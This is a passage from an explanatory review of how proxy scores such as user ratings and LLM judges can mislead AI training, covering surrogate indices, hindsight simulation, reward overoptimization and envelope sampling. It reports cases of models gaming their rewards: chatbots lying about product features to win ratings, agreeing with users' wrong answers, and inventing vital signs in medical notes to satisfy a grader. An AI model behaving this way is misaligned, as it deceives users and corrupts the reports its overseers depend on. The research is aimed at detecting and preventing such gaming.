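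These results show that approval and intentions can move in opposite directions. They are weaker evidence about welfare, because nobody checked whether the participants later apologised or their relationships suffered, and some people in the live chats may have been in the right. The experiments also compared the sycophantic chatbot only with one that disapproved, so they don't show the effect of a neutral reply. Still, the finding matters for any score that includes people outside the conversation, since a missing apology would be a loss to someone who never rates the reply.

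Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a related problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated classifier to search for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

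Most of these conversations show only a potential for harm, and people who leave feedback may differ from other users. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some people may want to defer to an adviser. But they did find actual harm in some cases. In about 50, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In roughly 50 others, users acted on conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had supported, and most of them still held those beliefs. Asking for approval later is therefore only a partial solution. A survey a month later might pick up the regret over the messages, but the people with false beliefs would probably still say that Claude had helped them.

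#### Following advice without benefiting from it

A developer might hope that people follow advice when it is good for them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when people follow a model's advice. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight randomly assigned groups discussed their health, career or relationships with differently prompted versions of the model, and a control group talked about hobbies.

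Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, as did more than 60% of those given high-stakes advice. Their well-being had been lower than the control group's immediately after the conversation, perhaps because talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby, but by then it was no different. Immediate mood would thus have counted against the advice, and the rate at which people followed it would have counted in its favour, although the groups' well-being did not differ at follow-up.

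The trial can't rule out a small benefit. If the nine groups were about equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a lasting effect of roughly 0.19 standard deviations, before any adjustment for people's starting well-being, and that would be a large effect for one conversation. The control group also talked to a chatbot, and 59.5% of them reported following its advice, so the trial did not compare advice with no advice. Within the advice groups, giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and people who received this personalized advice also reported higher well-being than those who received impersonal advice. Following advice may therefore be some evidence of benefit, but much weaker evidence than the high rate of following suggests.

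Approval can also fall when care improves. In the field experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their medical consultations and found communication with physicians less smooth, though several of these estimates were imprecise. Their physicians prescribed less in categories with well-documented overuse and ordered more diagnostic tests. If overtreatment was the main problem, the patients were probably better off, but someone who looked only at the satisfaction survey would have concluded that they were worse off.

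### When an early signal can stand in for a late outcome

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a cancer trial that measures survival can take many years. They often measure a surrogate instead, such as the size of a tumour. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is legitimate. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the late outcome. The criterion requires

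$$Y \perp T \mid S,$$

which means that once we know someone's surrogate, knowing which treatment they received tells us nothing more about their outcome. If two patients have tumours of the same size, one on the new drug and one on the old, their chances of survival must be the same.

This is a much stronger requirement than S predicting Y. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The drug received accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two large trials had conflicting results on patients' symptoms and functioning.

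#### The surrogate index

A single signal will rarely meet the criterion, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use two datasets. An older one records the early signals and the late outcome, but not the treatment. A new experiment records the treatment and the early signals, but not the late outcome. The surrogate index is the late outcome that the older data predict for a person with signals s and background characteristics x:

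$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid S=s,\,X=x,\ \text{older data}\,].$$

In a randomised experiment, the estimated effect of the treatment is then

$$\tau=\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid T=1]-\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid T=0].$$

Suppose Y is a health score six months after a conversation about prescribed tablets. In the older data, each extra point in a user's rating is associated with a health score 0.12 higher. A new version of the chatbot raises ratings by 0.3 points, so ratings alone predict an improvement of 0.036. If the developer also uses data on who called their prescriber within a week, a rating point predicts an increase of 0.05 and a call predicts an increase of 0.40. The figure for ratings falls from 0.12 to 0.05 because satisfied users of the old version also tended to call. If the new version reduces the share of people who call by 10 percentage points, the predicted effect is 0.05 × 0.3 − 0.40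 × 0.10 = −0.025.

The method rests on three assumptions. Two of them, surrogacy and comparability, are the same ones that simulated respondents require.

| Assumption | For a rating and later health | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness: given X, who gets which treatment is unrelated to how they would fare | The developer assigns versions of the chatbot at random | Users choose the version themselves, and the sickest choose the more cautious one |
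| Surrogacy: given S and X, the treatment makes no further difference to Y | Similar users who give 5 stars are equally healthy later, whichever version they used | The new version earns 5 stars by reassuring people, the old one by informing them |
| Comparability: given S and X, Y has the same distribution in both datasets | 5 stars predict the same health this year as last year | This year's users rely on the chatbot more and see their doctor less |

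Athey and colleagues prove that data of this kind can't refute the three assumptions, because nobody in either dataset has both a recorded treatment and a recorded outcome. To check the assumptions, someone has to wait for the late outcome at least once. Athey and colleagues ran such a check on a job training programme in California that had nine years of employment records. They hid the later records for one site, Riverside, and learned the index from three other sites without using information about who had received training there. Signals from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over the nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full records. Estimates from the index can be more precise than estimates from the real outcome because the index leaves out variation that the early signals don't explain, much of which is luck.

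They recommend building a library of indices that have predicted the long-term effects of many similar programmes. This is sensible for job training, where a new programme resembles earlier ones, but it is less clear that it would work for language models. In one of the paper's examples, clicks predict purchases in older data from informative advertisements, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the website to the index reduces this error. Training a language model to maximise an index is a search for new ways to raise the signals, and some of these will probably raise the signals without improving the long-term outcome, as clickbait does.

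A developer can reduce the risk by continuing to collect some late outcomes. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that the surrogate index inherits any bias in its prediction model, and compares it with methods that correct the predictions using the known outcomes of participants who enrolled early. Physicians' reviews correct an LLM judge in the same way, though here the main difficulty in getting a label is the wait.

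#### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes and still make those outcomes worse. The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats. The trial randomised patients whose irregular heartbeats had already been suppressed by the drugs. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, because the drugs harmed the heart in another way.

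There are several ways for a chatbot to produce the same pattern:

- **A separate harmful effect.** Flattery makes a user more satisfied and, independently of the satisfaction, less willing to apologise.
- **A common cause.** People with minor problems are easier to satisfy and also recover sooner. Satisfaction then predicts recovery without contributing to it, and even a slightly harmful change can look good.
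- **Effects on different people.** Suppose satisfaction leads half of users to act on good advice, so each extra point improves their outcome by 1. It leads the other half to stop looking for help they need, so each point worsens theirs by 0.4. On average, a point is worth +0.3. A new version raises satisfaction by 0.1 in the first half and by 1 in the second. Average satisfaction rises by 0.55, but the average outcome changes by (0.1 × 1 − 1 × 0.4)/2 = −0.15.

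An index that includes each user's group would catch the last problem, but the developer would have to know that the groups exist.

### Simulating the outcome before asking for a rating

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation to avoid waiting for outcomes. A language model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating.

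The argument starts from the difference between foresight and hindsight. Let U be the utility that the user eventually gets, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less. When someone rates a conversation as soon as it ends, they have to guess U from their current beliefs b. Hindsight replaces those beliefs with the simulator's estimate P of the state of the world, s:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[\,U\,],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[\,U\,].$$

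The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on offer has it. A suitable purchase scores +1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says that television A has 8K, and the shopper is 95% sure that this is true, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0, so the lie scores higher. If a simulator put the chance that A has 8K at only 2%, the purchase would score 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and the honest answer would score higher.

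#### The shopping task

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. For each conversation, they created three items, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features but the customer could not, so the customer had to ask. The customer then bought one of the items or nothing. The paper defines "true utility" as

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing,}\\ -1 & \text{if the item doesn't meet the requirement,}\\ c_{\min}/c_{\text{paid}} & \text{if it does,}\end{cases}$$

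where c_paid is the price the customer paid and c_min is the price of the cheapest item that meets the requirement. Someone who pays $1,800 when a suitable television costs $1,500 gets 0.83.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was better. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and a test set of 1,200 examples. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained with DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. Satisfaction scores range from −1 to 1.

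| Training | Satisfaction | "True utility" |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight from a small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility, as the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. Average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, since no other result scores below zero. Hindsight training produced lower satisfaction but positive utility. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice. The effect also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for false statements, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after hindsight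 training.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with help from Llama-3-8B chatbots trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement for their purchase, asked about the products, chose whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. They then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to keep the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
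|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| "True utility" | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they didn't show that one chatbot was misleading people. This is good evidence for the basic claim, although the participants used pre-written questions and answers and pursued requirements the researchers had assigned. The "late" outcome also came within the same session.

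#### Does an inaccurate simulator matter?

Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead even when the simulator makes mistakes, because the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the user. The chatbot's statements therefore can't make the simulator's prediction more optimistic.

This prevents one kind of misleading score but not others. Suppose the simulator wrongly assigns a 90% probability to television A having 8K. Buying A then scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the honest answer still scores 0. The chatbot's words don't change the simulator's estimate, but they do affect whether the customer buys A, so training again rewards the lie. The simulator's errors are harmless only if they don't favour some of the user's choices over others.

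The evaluator also sees the conversation along with the simulated outcome, so a charming chatbot may get a better rating for the same result. Hindsight covers only a limited period. The paper proves an upper bound on the error from ignoring later rewards, which shrinks exponentially as this period gets longer but can start very high. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step and count for 1% less with every further step, a simulation that stops after four steps could miss up to 95 of a possible 100 points. After 500 steps, it could miss at most 0.65.

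The result with the small simulator in the first table is somewhat reassuring, because utility still reached 0.12 even though the simulator was the chatbot's own model and predicted outcomes less accurately. But the outcome in the shop depends mostly on facts in a product table. It would be much harder to predict whether a café will fail or whether a grieving man will be less lonely next year, and a simulator might share the chatbot's misconceptions about both.

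The measure of success, "true utility", is also narrower than its name suggests. Liang and colleagues chose a formula that treats an unsuitable cable and an unsuitable refrigerator as equally bad and ignores everything about a product except its price and one requirement. The formula works well for detecting lies about products. In the terms used for the ideal score, though, it is a label Y, which is usually hard to obtain but easy to compute in an artificial shop, so the results don't show that hindsight training would raise W.

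### Learning at several time scales

Rastogi and colleagues use real feedback at every time scale, but give the late feedback a much smaller job. In their video example, the platform observes clicks immediately, return visits weekly and subscription renewals at a still slower rate. The method has two stages:

1. Use the plentiful early feedback to learn a family of reasonable policies. The developer can modify one trained policy in several ways, for example by filtering suspected clickbait more or less strictly, or can train with different weights on clicks, likes and purchases.
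2. Use the scarce late feedback to learn which member of the family to use for which kind of user.

A result from learning theory explains why this saves data. Let P describe where learning starts, Q the policies it should reach and n the number of late observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

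Fewer late observations are needed the closer the starting point is to the best policy for the late outcome. In an example with 50 parameters, early feedback is enough to set 49 correctly, so late feedback is needed to adjust only one. This reduces the late data needed by about 98%, which could shorten collection from years to weeks. The calculation doesn't count the early data, which is easy to collect.

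A chatbot developer might use ratings to train five versions that range from very reassuring to very blunt, assign them to users at random, and compare how the users are doing three months later. Choosing among five versions needs far less late data than adjusting billions of parameters. This approach differs from hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a complex task into subgoals. It also differs from recommender systems in which someone fixes the long-term intervention in advance, because it uses the late data to choose the intervention.

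The savings depend on early feedback being mostly right. If all five versions have learned from ratings never to ask about side effects, we can use late outcomes to pick the least harmful version, but not to produce one that asks. RLHS, by contrast, can change any part of a reply, but the changes help only where the simulator predicts outcomes correctly.

### Alignment myopia

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) names the general problem in its title, and defines it as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. The paper reviews research on four aspects of well-being, and finds in each that the benefits visible in a rating differ from the possible harms of prolonged use.

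| Aspect | Immediate benefit | Possible later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less effort, faster work | Weaker critical thinking and expertise |
| Social health | Advice, company, less loneliness | Weaker social skills, withdrawal from people |
| Emotional well-being | Comfort at any hour | Dependence, less tolerance for conflict |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, a place to explore ideas | Less trust in one's own judgement |

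The evidence varies in strength, and many of the larger claims about society are still speculative. One of the firmer examples is a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. Some findings suggest benefits instead. For example, AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network. Denton and colleagues also say that training methods are not the only cause of these risks, so a better score wouldn't remove all of them.

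The harms their review describes build up over many conversations, so neither Liang and colleagues' simulated purchase nor a survey three weeks after one conversation would reveal them. Even a long follow-up of individual users would miss some of them. If a chatbot helps each writer but leads them all to similar ideas, every user may report a benefit while the culture loses variety.

### Which late outcomes have reached training

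This research has rarely used late outcomes as training targets. Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being weeks later, and Athey and colleagues measured employment over nine years, but both used these outcomes to evaluate an intervention. Liang and colleagues did train language models on consequences, but these consequences were simulated by a language model. Rastogi and colleagues tested their method on recommendation and conversation tasks, and the late rewards they describe are return visits and subscription renewals.

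A company can most easily use those last two outcomes, because it already records them for every customer. They arrive late, and they measure whether people come back, which is not the same as whether they are better off. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that made them less likely to apologise. A follow-up survey like the one proposed for an optional well-being mode would be a more direct measure, though people with false beliefs might still rate the chatbot highly. For health advice, the developer could ask a small group of volunteers for their blood pressure readings, which don't depend on what they think of the chatbot.

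## What happens when a proxy is optimised

A developer can use a proxy for three purposes, and each requires something different of it:

- Estimating one policy's value: the proxy's average must be close to the average ideal score for that policy's responses.
- Choosing between policies: the averages must come out in the right order. An error of 0.1 does no harm if it is the same for every policy.
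- Training: the policy that results from raising the proxy score must have a high ideal value too.

A proxy can usually meet the first two requirements if it accurately scores the responses that models commonly give. The third is harder to meet because training searches for responses with high proxy scores, and some responses score highly only because the proxy overrates them.

### A rare error can become common

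Dandapanthula and colleagues give the example of a judge that mistakenly rewards a rare bad output. Such an error can look small at first. Suppose bad responses have a starting probability of 0.01, a true score of −1 and a proxy score of +1, while good ones score 0 on both. The average proxy score is then 0.01 and the average true score is −0.01, a difference of only 0.02. The proxy's mean squared error also looks small, at 0.01 × 2² = 0.04.

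Fully optimising the penalised objective multiplies each starting probability by e^(βS), then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is called an exponential tilt. With β = 5, the weight of the bad responses becomes 0.01 × 148 = 1.48, and the weight of the good ones stays at 0.99. Bad responses therefore make up 1.48/(1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%, of the trained model's responses.

| β | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
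|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% | 97% |

At β = 5, the average proxy score has risen from 0.01 to 0.60, while the average true score has fallen from −0.01 to −0.60. The error measured at the start was a poor predictor of this drop because it weights each mistake by how often the starting model makes it, and training changes those weights exponentially. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats RLHF as the same kind of tilt and also finds that it can amplify errors in the reward.

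A proxy with such a flaw can still rank ordinary models correctly. Suppose a model has three possible replies to the question about the tablets. The careful explanation has a true score of 0.6 and "see a doctor" has 0.3, and the proxy, an LLM judge, scores both correctly. The third reply cites an invented study to show that stopping is safe. Its true score is −1, but the judge gives it +1 because of the citation. In the table, models A, B and C each give this third reply once in a thousand times, and they give the careful one 30%, 50% and 70% of the time.

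| Policy | Invented study | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 0.391 | 0.389 |
| Model B | 0.1% | 0.451 | 0.449 |
| Model C | 0.1% | 0.511 | 0.509 |
| A after training, β = 5 | 1.6% | 0.505 | 0.474 |
| A after training, β = 10 | 14% | 0.629 | 0.349 |
| A after training, β = 15 | 57% | 0.824 | −0.311 |

The three untrained models' average proxy scores are close to their average true scores and rank the models in the same order. Moderate training on the proxy raises the true score, because the careful reply becomes more common. The true score peaks near β = 6 and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

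*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023) made this pattern well known. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against learned reward models and plotted how a second, "gold" score changed as the optimisation got stronger. The gold score also came from a reward model, so the curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's and can't show at what point people would have been worse off.

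In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of training on it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it. With PPO, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy was 0.61, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. Accuracy was a better predictor when the test comparisons included responses near the top of the true ranking. This makes sense because training moves the policy towards such responses.

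### Which proxies are safe to optimise

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise its average while lowering the average true score. Joar Skalse and colleagues studied this property in 2022, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that essentially every pair of reward functions is hackable.

When a policy can give any mixture of responses, raising the proxy score can lower the true score even if the proxy ranks the responses correctly. Suppose three replies have true scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and proxy scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle reply averages 0.30 on the proxy and 0.20 on the true score. One that gives the best reply 40% of the time and the worst 60% averages 0.24 on both. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy score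 and lowers the true one. A proxy that varies at all can avoid this only if it can be obtained from the true score by multiplying all scores by one positive number and adding a constant for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum found that these changes leave every comparison between models unchanged.

But hackability only means that a harmful change of policy exists, and training may never make that change. In the example, the same reply is best on both scores, so strong optimisation of the proxy would find it. A developer who only has to choose between models A, B and C could also use a hackable proxy safely.

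Cross and colleagues ask what unlimited optimisation could do. They imagine researchers who check a proxy against human values and accept it if it is wrong about no more than a certain share of all possible states of the world. One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings:

| Setting | Human value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
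| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy scores three of the four settings correctly, but a powerful enough optimiser will always choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, one wrongly scored state is enough for such a catastrophe. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so a proxy could score 99.9999% of them correctly and still fail. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophe requires the proxy to score all of those wrongly, plus one other state.

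These are worst cases because they assume the error falls where it does the most damage, and the actual damage could be smaller. But a language model has far more possible replies than a junction has settings, and nobody can check them all.

#### Limiting the optimisation

Cross and colleagues see their results as a reason to limit optimisation. They mention quantilizers, which select at random from the top fraction q of options. If a quantilizer ranks the starting model's responses by the proxy, no response can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that model. With q = 10%, the bad responses in the first example would rise from 1% to 10% of the output, however high the proxy scored them. A KL penalty with a fixed β doesn't guarantee such a limit, because the increase in a response's probability depends on the size of its score. If the judge gave the bad responses +2 instead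 of +1, they would make up 99.6% of the output at β = 5.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion about agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under the conditions they assume, random or simple behaviour is safe, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe, and limiting its capabilities by the right amount leads to good outcomes. Making the objective safe would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want, and each human choice between two options supplies at most one bit.

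#### Qualities the proxy leaves out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that omit something people care about. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) describes their 2020 model, in which the state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. More of any feature is better but requires more resources, which are limited. The proxy depends on only some of the features. They proved that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, reducing an omitted feature would free resources to increase an included one, which would raise the proxy further.

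Suppose the true utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. The best feasible state is x = y = 3.32, with a true utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true utility of 4.25.

The rubric that gave no points for asking about side effects could also lead a chatbot to stop asking about them if it limited the reply's length, because the question would take up words that could have earned points. Without a length limit, asking the question would not lower the score, so training would not push the chatbot to drop it.

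Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also argued that optimising such a proxy eventually does harm. Their argument requires that, for any level of utility, the states that the available resources allow and that are at least that good form a closed and bounded (compact) set, even if we ignore the features' lower limits. This condition holds exactly when optimising the proxy can push true utility below any given level, provided that the lower limit on some omitted feature is low enough.

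Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower limits may not be low. Someone who starts at x = y = 2 has a total of 4, and maximising x raises it to 4.25. Someone who starts at x = y = 3 has a total of 6 and ends up worse off. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. If x + y is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, compactness fails, yet maximising x still leads to the same corner. Neth suggests checking instead whether the best feasible states contain more than the minimum of some omitted feature. If they do, maximising the proxy can't lead to any of them.

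Neth's objections do not affect the first theorem. A developer can still expect optimisation to remove any quality the proxy omits if that quality competes for resources with what the proxy counts. Whether people end up worse off than before depends on where the model started and how much they lose when the omitted quality disappears.

### Choosing which responses experts should label

Random samples of the starting model's responses usually miss rare errors, so a developer who wants to train the model needs labels on responses that training could make common. Dandapanthula and colleagues turn this idea into a method called envelope sampling.

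#### The regret bound

Let R be the cheap score S after the developer has repaired it with some costly labels Y, and let ρ be the distribution from which the labelled responses come. Regret is the gap between the best possible policy and the one trained on R, where a policy's quality is its average Y minus the KL penalty. The paper proves that

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\;\times\;\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\rho(y)}\;\times\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(Y-R).$$

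Here π_t is the policy that training would produce from the mixed score (1 − t)R + tY. As t goes from 0 to 1, π_t changes from the policy the developer gets to the best one. The variance measures the error left in R on the kind of responses that experts label. Only variation in the error matters, because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect training. The middle term, the coverage factor, is the largest factor by which any response could be more common under these policies than in the labelled sample.

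The proof starts from an exact formula, in which the regret equals

$$\beta\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(Y-R)\,dt.$$

An error on a response therefore matters more when the policies between the trained one and the best one give that response more often. The developer can measure errors only under ρ, so the bound multiplies the measured errors by the coverage factor.

In the first example, suppose the labels come from the starting model and nobody has repaired the score. The variance is only 0.04, but bad responses are 60 times as common after training, so the coverage factor is 60 and the bound is 2.5 × 60 × 0.04, or about 6. The actual regret is 1.02. If half the labelled responses were bad, the coverage factor would be only 2 and the variance would be 1. The bound would still be high, at 5, but the error would be obvious from the labels, and repairing it would reduce the variance.

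#### The envelope

The developer can't calculate the coverage factor, because it depends on Y for responses that nobody has labelled. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that Y and R both lie within a certain distance of S. They then find each response's highest probability under any policy trained on a score within that distance of S. These probabilities form the envelope. Rescaling the envelope to sum to one gives the labelling distribution with the lowest worst-case coverage factor.

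The envelope has a simple formula. If p is the probability of a response under a model trained on the unrepaired score S, then its height is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-\beta\sigma}},\qquad \sigma=\min\Big\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\;c\Big\}.$$

M limits the typical size of the error in S and c limits its largest size. In the example, with M = 1 and c = 2, the envelope divides the labels equally between good and bad responses. In practice the procedure is as follows:

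1. Train a temporary copy of the model on S.
2. Have the copy write responses, and keep each with a probability that is higher if the copy rarely gives that response.
3. Ask experts to label the responses kept.
4. Use the labels to repair S, for example by rewriting the judge's rubric.
5. Train the original model on the repaired score.

The second step can be very slow. In some of the simulations, it would have taken millions of attempts to keep one response. The alternative is to train the copy further, with a bonus for responses it rarely gives. This worked in small simulations, but Dandapanthula and colleagues haven't shown that it works for full language models.

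Using the envelope can save many labels. Suppose the starting model gives bad responses with total probability ε, these responses fall into K kinds, and the developer can correct a kind only after seeing a label for it. Finding every kind takes on the order of K log K labels with the envelope and (K log K)/ε with the starting model. If ε is 1%, the starting model requires about 100 times as many labels.

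#### Invented vital signs and flattering answers

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote notes of medical visits from transcripts, and the larger Qwen3-8B graded them for completeness. The grader gave credit for documented vital signs without checking that they were in the transcript. In one visit, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note reported a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures, and the grader gave it 18 points out of 18.

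GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true scores in place of physicians. For each method, a related model rewrote the grader's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. Only 1.6% of the starting model's notes invented three or more vital signs, so a sample of eight had about a 12% chance of including one. After 128 training updates with a rubric based on eight of the starting model's notes, 19.8% of notes invented three or more, and average quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. With a rubric based on envelope samples, 1.0% did, and average quality was 0.658. The envelope samples therefore prevented the damage, but the notes were hardly better than before training.

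In the second experiment, a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the model could give either that answer or the correct one. The researchers told the judge to reward agreement with the user. They calculated the effect of training from the tilt formula, with β = 4. The starting model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and the calculated rate after training on the unrepaired judge was 37.7%.

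The table compares sources of labels, including simply labelling whatever the temporary copy writes. The trivia results are for 256 labels, and the medical results are for 64 updates.

| Source of labels | Wrong trivia answers | Three or more invented vital signs | Quality of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.65 |
| Starting model | 33.5% | 15.1% | 0.59 |
| Copy trained on the judge | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.68 |
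| Envelope | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.67 |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from labelling what a trained model writes. Developers already do something similar when they collect new comparisons on their latest model and retrain the reward model between rounds. The envelope's extra step helped on the trivia questions but not on the notes. It should matter more when a judge overrates several kinds of response by different amounts, because the copy then concentrates on the most overrated kind, and labels on its responses miss the others. In a simulation with four such responses, labels on the copy's responses left nearly all of the regret, while 64 envelope labels removed almost all of it.

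All of these methods repair only the difference between S and Y, so they can't correct an error that physicians share with the judge.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Only some errors in a proxy are dangerous. Shang and colleagues classify errors by how they affect how quickly training improves the true score.

| Error in the proxy | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Can cause reward hacking |
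| A bad but common response gets a middling score | Can stall training near that response |
| A response other than the best wrongly scores below the model's current average | Usually harmless |
| A very improbable response gets a wrong score | Negligible for a limited time |
| A middling but common response gets a low score | Can speed up training |

The last row is the surprising one. It follows from the tendency of training to stall near a common, middling response. In the simplest version of their model, where responses have nothing in common, the logit of response y (the number that the model converts into a probability) changes at the rate

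$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where r(y) is the score used in training and V is the policy's current average score. Suppose a model gives the careful reply about the tablets 1% of the time, "see a doctor" 50% and dangerous replies the rest, and the true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average is −0.08. The careful reply's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011 and that of "see a doctor" at 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, about 40 times as fast. The model therefore stalls at sending everyone to a doctor.

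Now suppose the proxy wrongly scores "see a doctor" at −1. The average falls to −0.98, and the careful reply becomes the only one whose logit rises. This proxy would be useless for estimating the model's value, since it is wrong about half of the replies, but the model would learn the careful reply sooner. So a proxy can fail the first requirement and still be good for training. This advantage depends on "see a doctor" having little in common with the careful reply, because if the two are similar, learning "see a doctor" can help the model learn the careful reply.

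Shang and colleagues compared two rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions in each reply. One gave half credit for each instruction, and the other gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half-credit reward could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only the half-credit reward worked.

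They also used the classification to improve the usual accuracy test for reward models by ignoring a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the model's average. Across four language models and 13 reward models, the new measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, and the "ground truth" was again a reward model. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from a test set whether a reward model is safe to train on.

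#### Rare responses and training time

The fourth row of the table and the example in which bad responses went from 1% to 60% are both correct. They seem to conflict because they describe different stages of training. The tilt formula gives the final policy, once training has reached the best trade-off between proxy score and KL penalty. Shang and colleagues' theorem covers training up to a fixed time T, which is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

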